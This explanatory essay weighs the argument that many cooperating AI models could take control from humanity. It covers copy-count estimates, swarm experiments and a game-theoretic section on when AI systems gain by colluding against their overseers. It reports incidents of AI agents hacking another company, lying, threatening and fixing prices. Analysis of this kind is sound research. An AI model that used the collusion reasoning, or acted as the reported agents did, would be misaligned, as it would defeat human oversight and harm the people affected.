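# Could many cooperating AI models end human control or human life? The argument and the objections

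## The claim, its terms and its steps

Some AI researchers and company leaders hold that many AI models, working together and more capable in total than all of humanity, could take control of the world and then decide whether people live or die. They mean systems that AI companies may build within years, and few of them think today's systems could do it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued one of the bluntest versions. It said that AI systems could literally defeat the combined forces of the entire world, after which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The claim depends on further claims about what the companies will build, how the models will behave towards one another and towards people, who would win a conflict, and whether the losers would get a second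 chance.

### Models, copies and agents

A model is a large file of numbers, set through an expensive process called training. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run it thousands of times at once, and each running session is called a copy, or instance. Engineers call a copy an agent when it works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser.

A multi-model system consists of many models, or many copies of one model, that exchange information and work on shared tasks. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to make an online shop accept payments in a second currency. The agent splits up the job and starts four more agents. One changes the price database, one rewrites the checkout page, one writes tests, and one checks all the changes for mistakes. When a test fails, the testing agent posts the error in a shared file, where the checkout agent finds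 it and tries again. All five agents may be copies of the same model, or the reviewer may be a different model from another company, since a different model tends to catch different mistakes.

Work of roughly this kind is now common inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several teams at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents handled much of that work. People still set the research priorities, and they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the jobs lasting four to eight hours that agents completed successfully. A system that needs human help that often could not take over, so the claim depends on agents coming to need less of it.

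### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far exceed the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

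A multi-model system is a candidate for collective superintelligence. Corporations are the nearest everyday comparison, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful than any existing human group. Like other groups, corporations do best at work that divides into parts. The reading-group guide points out that ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner. Pollock, in his notes on *Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a loosely organised collective could not solve some problems at all, because their parts depend on each other so heavily that nobody can check a solution piece by piece. Bostrom thought some kinds of strategic thinking might be among these problems. This is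 a difficulty for the takeover argument, since a takeover would need a good deal of strategy.

Bostrom had two answers. First, each of the three forms of superintelligence can lead to the others. For example, a collective that is good at research could design a quality superintelligence and let it plan the strategy. Second, a "copy clan", his name for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid much of the infighting that slows human organisations down. Whether real copies share a goal is an empirical question that the definition of a copy does not settle. A collective superintelligence would also not have to be wise. Bostrom imagined an organisation that could run most businesses and invent most technologies but still neglect some basic danger, grow explosively for a short while, and collapse.

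### What "smarter than all of humanity" means

The phrase has two readings, and people confuse them. It can mean that an AI is better than any individual person at each task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a similar way, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The phrase can also mean that AI systems together could outperform all people working together. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, distinguished between the two at Davos in January 2026. He expected AI to be smarter than any individual by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031 (PPC Land, *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk*, 2026).

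Neither reading implies the other. One copy that beats the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law is still a single worker, and eight billion people with factories and universities would get far more done. A vast number of copies, each about as able as a competent professional, might outproduce humanity even though no single copy is remarkable. Karnofsky's argument concerns this second case. He discussed Bostrom's imagined "cognitive superpowers" but set them aside because he thought AIs of human ability could win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources.

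Even the collective reading is stronger than the argument requires. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that an AI does not have to match every human ability to be very dangerous; "it just needs to surpass enough of them." A system that was useless at nursing and comedy could still prevail if it were far better at breaking into computers and at planning. But being smarter in total would not by itself give a system money, factories or weapons, so a separate argument has to show how it would get them.

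### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential risk, as Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002), threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is either of those outcomes. Eleven years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted the outcomes into four classes:

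- Human extinction, before humanity has developed its technology to near the feasible limit.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches that limit.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

So people can survive an existential catastrophe. For example, AI systems might keep several billion humans fed and healthy on a few reserves and use everything else for ends that no human cares about. Nobody would have died, but neither these people nor their descendants would ever have a say in what happens to the world. That would be permanent disempowerment, and it would count as flawed realisation if the AI systems went on to develop technology to its limits. How long the disempowerment lasts also matters. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire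 that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. An AI dictatorship that people overthrew after ten years would belong in the same class.

Bostrom's definition uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes AI systems. If they killed every human being and built their own civilisation, this would therefore be an existential catastrophe only if they went on to create little of value. Most people in the public debate simply mean that human beings die out or lose control of their future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. If an AI takeover left people a one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining control, their potential would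 still exist, strictly speaking, but nearly all of the expected value would be gone.

Everyday usage is looser still. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that when insiders give their odds of "doom", some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who quote the same percentage may therefore be predicting different things.

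### The argument in six steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI companies build the system: a very large number of models or copies whose combined abilities exceed those of all people working together, at least in the areas that would decide a conflict.
2. Its parts act together. Copies that work for different owners on different jobs cooperate on a large scale, in ways that their human overseers did not ask for.
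3. The system wants something that conflicts with human control. "Wants" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour: in many situations, and around obstacles, the system steers towards some outcome, and people who could correct it or switch it off are among the obstacles.
4. It can win. If the system tries to take control, people cannot stop it, even with their armies and whatever software still obeys them.
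5. The loss is permanent. People never regain control.
6. People's fate then depends on the system's aims. It may kill them, confine them or leave them alone, and no one else has the power to decide otherwise.

Steps 1 to 5 are enough for an existential catastrophe. Extinction also requires either that killing people would help the system achieve its aims or that the system is indifferent to side effects that kill them. Step 6 follows almost directly from steps 4 and 5, so most of the dispute concerns the earlier steps.

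Karnofsky argued for step 4 first. He asked his readers to grant steps 2 and 3 by assuming that, "for some weird reason", AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He thought step 4 alone justified worry, because few things in the world could end civilisation if they "tried", and anyone about to create one should, in his view, have to explain why it would not be dangerous. That is a reasonable view about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that steps 2 and 3 are true. Karnofsky explicitly left the question of motives for later posts.

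Critics mostly attack one or two of the steps. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects step 1. His *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* argues that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough, and that the companies fill the gap with a story from the 1960s in which AI programs ever better versions of itself. The story's age is not evidence against it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He has seen results that Newport has not, though he also leads the research he is judging. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a more basic objection, that the biggest problem with Bostrom's book is its treatment of what intelligence is. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, point to the philosopher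 David Thorstad's 2025 paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" as possibly among the strongest arguments against runaway self-improvement. Even if Thorstad is right, Karnofsky's version of the argument would still stand, because it requires a great many copies of human-level AI but no runaway self-improvement.

Others expect a balance of power, in which no single actor can bring civilisation down because many companies and governments will have AI. This counts against step 2 if the AIs stay on their owners' sides. Karnofsky replied that it fails if the AIs share goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, because then only the totals of AIs and of people matter. Both positions are coherent, but they differ on how AI systems from rival owners would behave.

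Many commentators reject step 3 because the dangerous aims they see belong to people. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans. The two fears are compatible, and Pachocki expects the line between them to blur, because an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator intended. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* grants that an AI's goals may diverge from those of its makers but still considers subjugation or eradication quite unlikely. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, where powerful agents often end up cooperating with or avoiding each other. In its examples, however, both sides are powerful. If step 4 is true, people would no longer be a powerful side, so the objection depends on step 4 being false or at least not yet true.

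There is agreement on one point about step 4. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Steps 5 and 6 attract fewer objections, perhaps because people who reject step 3 don't need to dispute them. Some people ask whether defeat by AIs would be so bad, since AIs might have rights too. Karnofsky was open to AI rights, but he expected the victorious AIs to run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, which might not include preventing suffering.

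### From Turing to September 2026

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) recounts that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a loop of self-improvement, in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Bostrom developed this into a book-length argument in 2014, and Karnofsky shifted the emphasis to the number of AI systems in 2022. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

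The argument reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini thought the public was readier to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders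 warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, not fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future.

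Critics called the warnings hype that would raise the companies' valuations. That is hard to argue in Coxon's case, because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Forlini's stronger criticism is that Coxon offered no documents, described no specific incident and named no project that anyone could shut down. The posts are good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, because readers cannot inspect whatever persuaded them.

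NDTV reported in *AI could kill us all by decade end* that Hubinger also said he considered the risk from present models low but feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. These remarks mainly concern step 1 and leave open whether the danger would come from one system or many. The multi-model version became prominent on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year.

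## How many models could add up to more than humanity

A swarm that could take over the internet would need many capable agents. The usual reason for expecting that many is that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so anyone with enough computing power to train a model can also run many copies.

### Karnofsky's sum

Karnofsky turned this into a number. He took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and how much it would take to run that AI afterwards. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can use them to run copies:

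copies running for a year = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × seconds in a year)

In the example on Cold Takes, training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the developer could run a little over 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel more than a thousand times and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. (The formula spreads the training budget over a year. If the training run had lasted only six months, the same chips could run about 600 million copies at once.)

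According to the post's footnotes, its estimate assumes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate for running each copy, and ten times the training computation she expected to be available in 2036, the year of Karnofsky's example. Each choice raises the answer tenfold. With Cotra's figures for both, the result is about 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of the US armed forces than to the population of a large country. Karnofsky pointed out that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his, because human-level AI would then arrive later and need more computation to train. That is fair, but the estimate is only a rough guide, because adjusting two uncertain inputs can change it a hundredfold.

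He also meant it as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on each chip, and he thought this could soon produce a population of billions.

### The same sum with 2026 chips

In 2022 Karnofsky had to guess at hardware fourteen years away, but estimates can now start from chips in production. Li and Bye (2026) made one in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The supply of fast memory limits how many AI chips can be made, so they used projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it could supply. They then multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at the same time. This gave tens to hundreds of millions of agents for today's most capable models, and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper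 to run.

An agent that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, a little over four times a full-time job. The top-model agents would therefore work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and the cheaper agents as many as 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, and the world has about 5 billion people of working age. So AI agents could overtake humanity in hours worked with hardware that is already on order or planned, though delays in building data centres could push the date back. Li and Bye note that the quality of the work varies, which this comparison doesn't account for.

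The total is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that chips can get faster at running models by much more than their raw calculating speed suggests. Two more years at the 4.6-fold pace would multiply capacity by about 21. That would require continued gains in efficiency, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

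The best models are expensive to run, though, which could make the population much smaller. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and an agent on a day-long job builds up a long record of files, error messages and its own earlier steps. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, a chip has to fetch from memory both the numbers that make up the model and the stored record of the session. Many sessions can share one fetch of the model, but each needs its own record, so a chip can serve fewer sessions as the records get longer.

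Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast about 3.4 million Nvidia chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run a large open model called Kimi K2.6. With short requests (8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out), the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens in, which is more like the work of an agent deep in a long job, they could produce only 500 million. Epoch assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, the chips could serve about 570 million sessions with short requests but only about 14 million with long ones. The number of sessions can therefore fall fortyfold without any change in the model or the hardware, and a model larger than Kimi would reduce it further.

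High running costs would probably delay a very large population by years, not decades.

If this kind of capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch estimates, it will make up a fortyfold handicap in about three years. At 4.6-fold growth, that would take about two and a half years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, which further weakens the objection. The objection would be much stronger if each new generation of models used up the savings by reasoning for longer, which is quite possible.

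Customers also want the chips. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, so most copies would be doing paid work, and a developer could not simply move all of them to its own project. The companies also may not be able to pay for the build-out. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new computing power served customers at current prices, it would have to bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. At its recent growth rate, the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

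### Whether more copies means more ability

Suppose the copies exist. A workforce of 300 million still may not achieve much more than a workforce of 3 million, because some work has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a program gains from extra processors, gives the limit for a single job. If N workers can share a fraction p of the job and the rest has to happen in sequence, then:

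speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and others could share 95 days of that work. The other 5 days of work have to happen one step after another. Twenty workers would finish in just under 10 days, a thousand would need a little over 5, and 300 million would still need 5, so adding workers can never make the project more than 20 times faster. But this limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to one job of a fixed size. If the task is to search a million separate programs for security holes, a million workers can all be useful.

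AI research falls somewhere in between, because it requires both ideas and chips to run experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, if the supply of chips stays fixed, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. Copies of an AI model also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

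Shared mistakes are a different problem. Suppose that N judges each estimate some quantity, that each one's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first does not. With r = 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and a billion are equivalent to about 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but copies of one model probably share many errors, since they share their training.

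In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents each to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

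Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent held only some of the decisive facts. With most models, the groups chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%.

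Shared errors matter less when answers are easy to check. An attacker who tries a thousand ways into a computer needs only one to work, and can see at once whether it did. Large numbers of models are therefore likely to help in the search for software flaws, and Anthropic tested this. Researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

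With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the independent agents were told to stay within the core code, while the coordinated agents could search anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token, so most of the apparent advantage came from the freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. The coordinated agents still used that freedom well. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. However, they missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Coordinated agents running another model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws, which suggests that the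 quality of each copy matters a good deal.

Swarms did much worse on work whose parts depend on each other. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With the older models, the share of code changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as the swarm grew. Two newer models avoided conflicting changes mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only the most recent model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. The games were bad in every case, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. These are limits of 2026 models and have already shifted between generations, but they show that a swarm can be much less capable than one would expect from its size.

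### What copies have that people lack

Human organisations run into the same limits, and copies have some advantages over them, the biggest of which is speed. Cotra compares a researcher whom AI makes ten times as productive to one who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues. Speed also shortens steps that have to happen in sequence. If each copy in the 100-day project worked ten times as fast as a person, the last 5 days would shrink to half a day, and the cap on the overall speedup would rise from 20-fold to 200-fold. Working faster doesn't help with steps that depend on the physical world, such as growing cells or building a factory.

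Copies of a model also share its skills. A country that wants more surgeons has to train each one for years, whereas a developer who improves a model can put the improvement into every copy. Engineers can also duplicate an agent in the middle of a job, along with everything it has learned so far.

AI agents can also share what they know more easily than people can, though the advantage is smaller than it looks. In a real attack by OpenAI agents, some agents used break-in methods that others had posted on a message board, and Cooperative AI's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that this made them more capable. What one agent discovers, all the others can learn to use within minutes. But Anthropic points out that an agent uses about as many tokens to pass on what it knows as to act on it. And although the agents in the hiring test could talk freely, most groups failed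 to bring up the facts that mattered.

Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes a future with AI models that are both numerous and individually outstanding. Epoch's calculations make the numbers plausible but have no bearing on the models' ability. Ability matters because a hundred million mediocre agents might never solve a problem that can't be divided into parts, as Bostrom warned.

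### How near such a system is

The best evidence of genius-level work comes from fields where others can check the result. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros obey it, and Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution.

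AI models can already do skilled computer security work cheaply. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build the attacks.

These feats are impressive but narrower than running a large organisation. Most forecasts of a country of geniuses therefore rest on AI speeding up AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests advanced AI models, had unusual access to the company and found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast,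 and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress is more significant than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, so by the square-root rule it would have to rise four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The two figures roughly agree, although Cotra's is very uncertain and self-reports can easily be too optimistic.

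Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, built new forecasts on METR's findings for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods gave the following dates for the superhuman researcher:

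| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software speed-up relative to general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

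The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods' errors are highly correlated. Most of the methods draw on information about a single company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on reports by Anthropic's own staff. Outsiders also cannot check the central estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

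The group's record is another reason for caution. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the group's forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the forecasters now think METR found. The forecasters say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. The February 2027 date comes from the same model. However, in all of this year's errors, progress arrived sooner than the group expected.

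A superhuman AI researcher would not by itself complete step 1, since it could be mediocre at much besides AI research. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would come much closer. Even if long jobs limited it to 14 million copies, each would be better than the best human specialist and would never need to sleep. Together, the copies could plausibly outperform all of humanity at work done on a computer. But they would be spread across several companies and millions of customers, and their abilities would add up only if they worked towards the same goal.

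## Whether the models would act together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. In miscoordination, the systems share an aim but interfere with each other, like the swarms whose changes to the fantasy game kept clashing. In conflict, they have different aims and work against each other. In collusion, they cooperate in ways their overseers did not want. A takeover by a multi-model system would require collusion, probably among models from rival companies.

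### Drexler's case for many systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion fairly easily. He argued this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He starts from the premise that superhuman ability does not require a single entity. In a large project, competing models could propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. People would choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people. A model that hid a back door in its plan for a power grid would succeed only if every critic, adviser and auditor missed it or kept quiet.

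Whether they would keep quiet depends on conditions that the designers control:

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| Defectors | The scheme works without everyone | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and aims | Histories differ and aims conflict |
| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Information flows through a few channels |
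| Decisions | Systems decide repeatedly and see each other's moves | Each decides once and sees little |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows all of the above | Each system knows only what its task requires |

Drexler argues that there are good engineering reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway, because several different models give better answers than one, and critics catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

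Adding different models protects against a joint scheme much more than adding copies of one model. Suppose each system has a 95% chance of going along with the scheme, and a single report would stop it. If 20 systems decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 systems, it is about 0.6%. But if all 100 are copies that always choose alike, the chance is still 95%.

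An experiment by Anthropic gives some support to the idea that AI systems can catch each other's lies. An agent had to choose between routes it could not see, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice contradictions because the reports overlapped. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the dishonest source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The other three sources were honest, so the test doesn't show what happens when sources collude.

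Keeping each system's knowledge narrow makes it harder for systems to conspire, but also harder for them to notice and report wrongdoing. Cooperative AI describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other copies of Claude. Each copy saw too little to recognise the crime.

Drexler's argument is about what people could build, and he mainly has in mind question-answering systems whose inputs the designers can control. But companies are building agents that browse the internet, often as teams of copies of one model. Such teams meet few of the conditions in the right-hand column.

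### When joining a scheme pays

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each have to choose whether to report a scheme against their overseers or join it. Neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below measure how well each outcome serves each system's own aims, with A's payoff first:

| | B reports | B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |
| A joins | 0, 6 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two AI models, A and B, can each join a scheme against their overseers or report it. If both join, the scheme succeeds. If only one joins, the overseers shut that model down and reward the other. Whatever B does, A does better by reporting. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B reports, and 6 instead of 5 if B joins. The same is true for B, so both report and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 5 they would each have got by joining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and overseers would like to keep AI systems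 in it.

Now suppose that A and B are copies of one model, and that A expects B to make the same choice as A with probability p. A's expected payoffs are:

joining: 5p

reporting: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

Joining is better if p is greater than 2/3. According to causal decision theory, however, A should count only the consequences that its choice causes, and its choice does not cause B's. A should therefore report even if it is certain that B will choose the same way. No one can determine by thought alone which way an AI would reason. Copies that choose alike can also all choose to betray each other. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

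Side payments can change the result even if the systems' choices are not correlated. Suppose each system can bind itself to pay the other 3 if the other joins. If B joins, A now gets 5 by joining and 3 by reporting. If B reports, A gets 3 by joining and 2 by reporting, so joining is better either way. Such a deal is hard to enforce, because somebody has to make a system that reports pay a partner that the overseers have already shut down. Programs that can inspect each other's code might enforce such deals better than human criminals do.

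How much the systems value success may matter most. If success is worth 100 to each system instead of 5, A should join whenever it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that B will. To make reporting the better choice in every case, the overseers would have to offer something worth more than 100, and it is hard to see what they could offer that beats control of the world. A and B would not need the same aim. If one wanted to prove theorems and the other to make money, both might still prefer to get rid of the off switch and flip a coin to settle the rest. This argument applies only to systems whose aims are large enough that controlling the world would help them.

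In a simulated market, Anthropic found that agents colluded with very little encouragement. Groups of three to eight agents sold goods that had cost them all the same, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Removing the private channel therefore did not prevent collusion, because the agents could get the information they needed from the prices. But the groups were small, the agents were similar, and they could see each other's moves round after round. Drexler would expect all these conditions to favour collusion. The agents also had no reward for informing on each other.

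Developers have a commercial reason to train agents for teamwork. An agent that manages a large job needs other agents to accept its assignments. According to Cooperative AI, OpenAI believes that training them to accept assignments was an important reason its agents deferred to one another when they broke into Hugging Face. If developers also reward agents for keeping messages short, the agents may develop shorthand that people cannot read.

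Training models to be rivals can also backfire. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened competitors and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. How AI systems treat each other evidently depends a good deal on choices that developers can reverse, at least while they can still see the behaviour.

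### When a group counts as one agent

A group can act together even if no member agreed to a scheme. For example, people say that a company is pursuing a strategy, although most of its employees may only be trying to keep their jobs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a test for when it is justified to describe a group this way. Under this test, a group counts as one agent if treating it as a single entity rationally pursuing a goal correctly predicts what it does, including how it responds when someone changes its circumstances.

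One of their examples is a common type of learning system with two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highest. The critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at high ratings, but together they behave like one agent that maximises reward. A system can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has.

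Jørgensen and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute. The researchers then changed some citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with the assumption that pollution would not change. When the median vote decided, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6%. Under a system that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, the error fell by 95%. When a randomly selected citizen decided for the country, the error rose by 9.3%.

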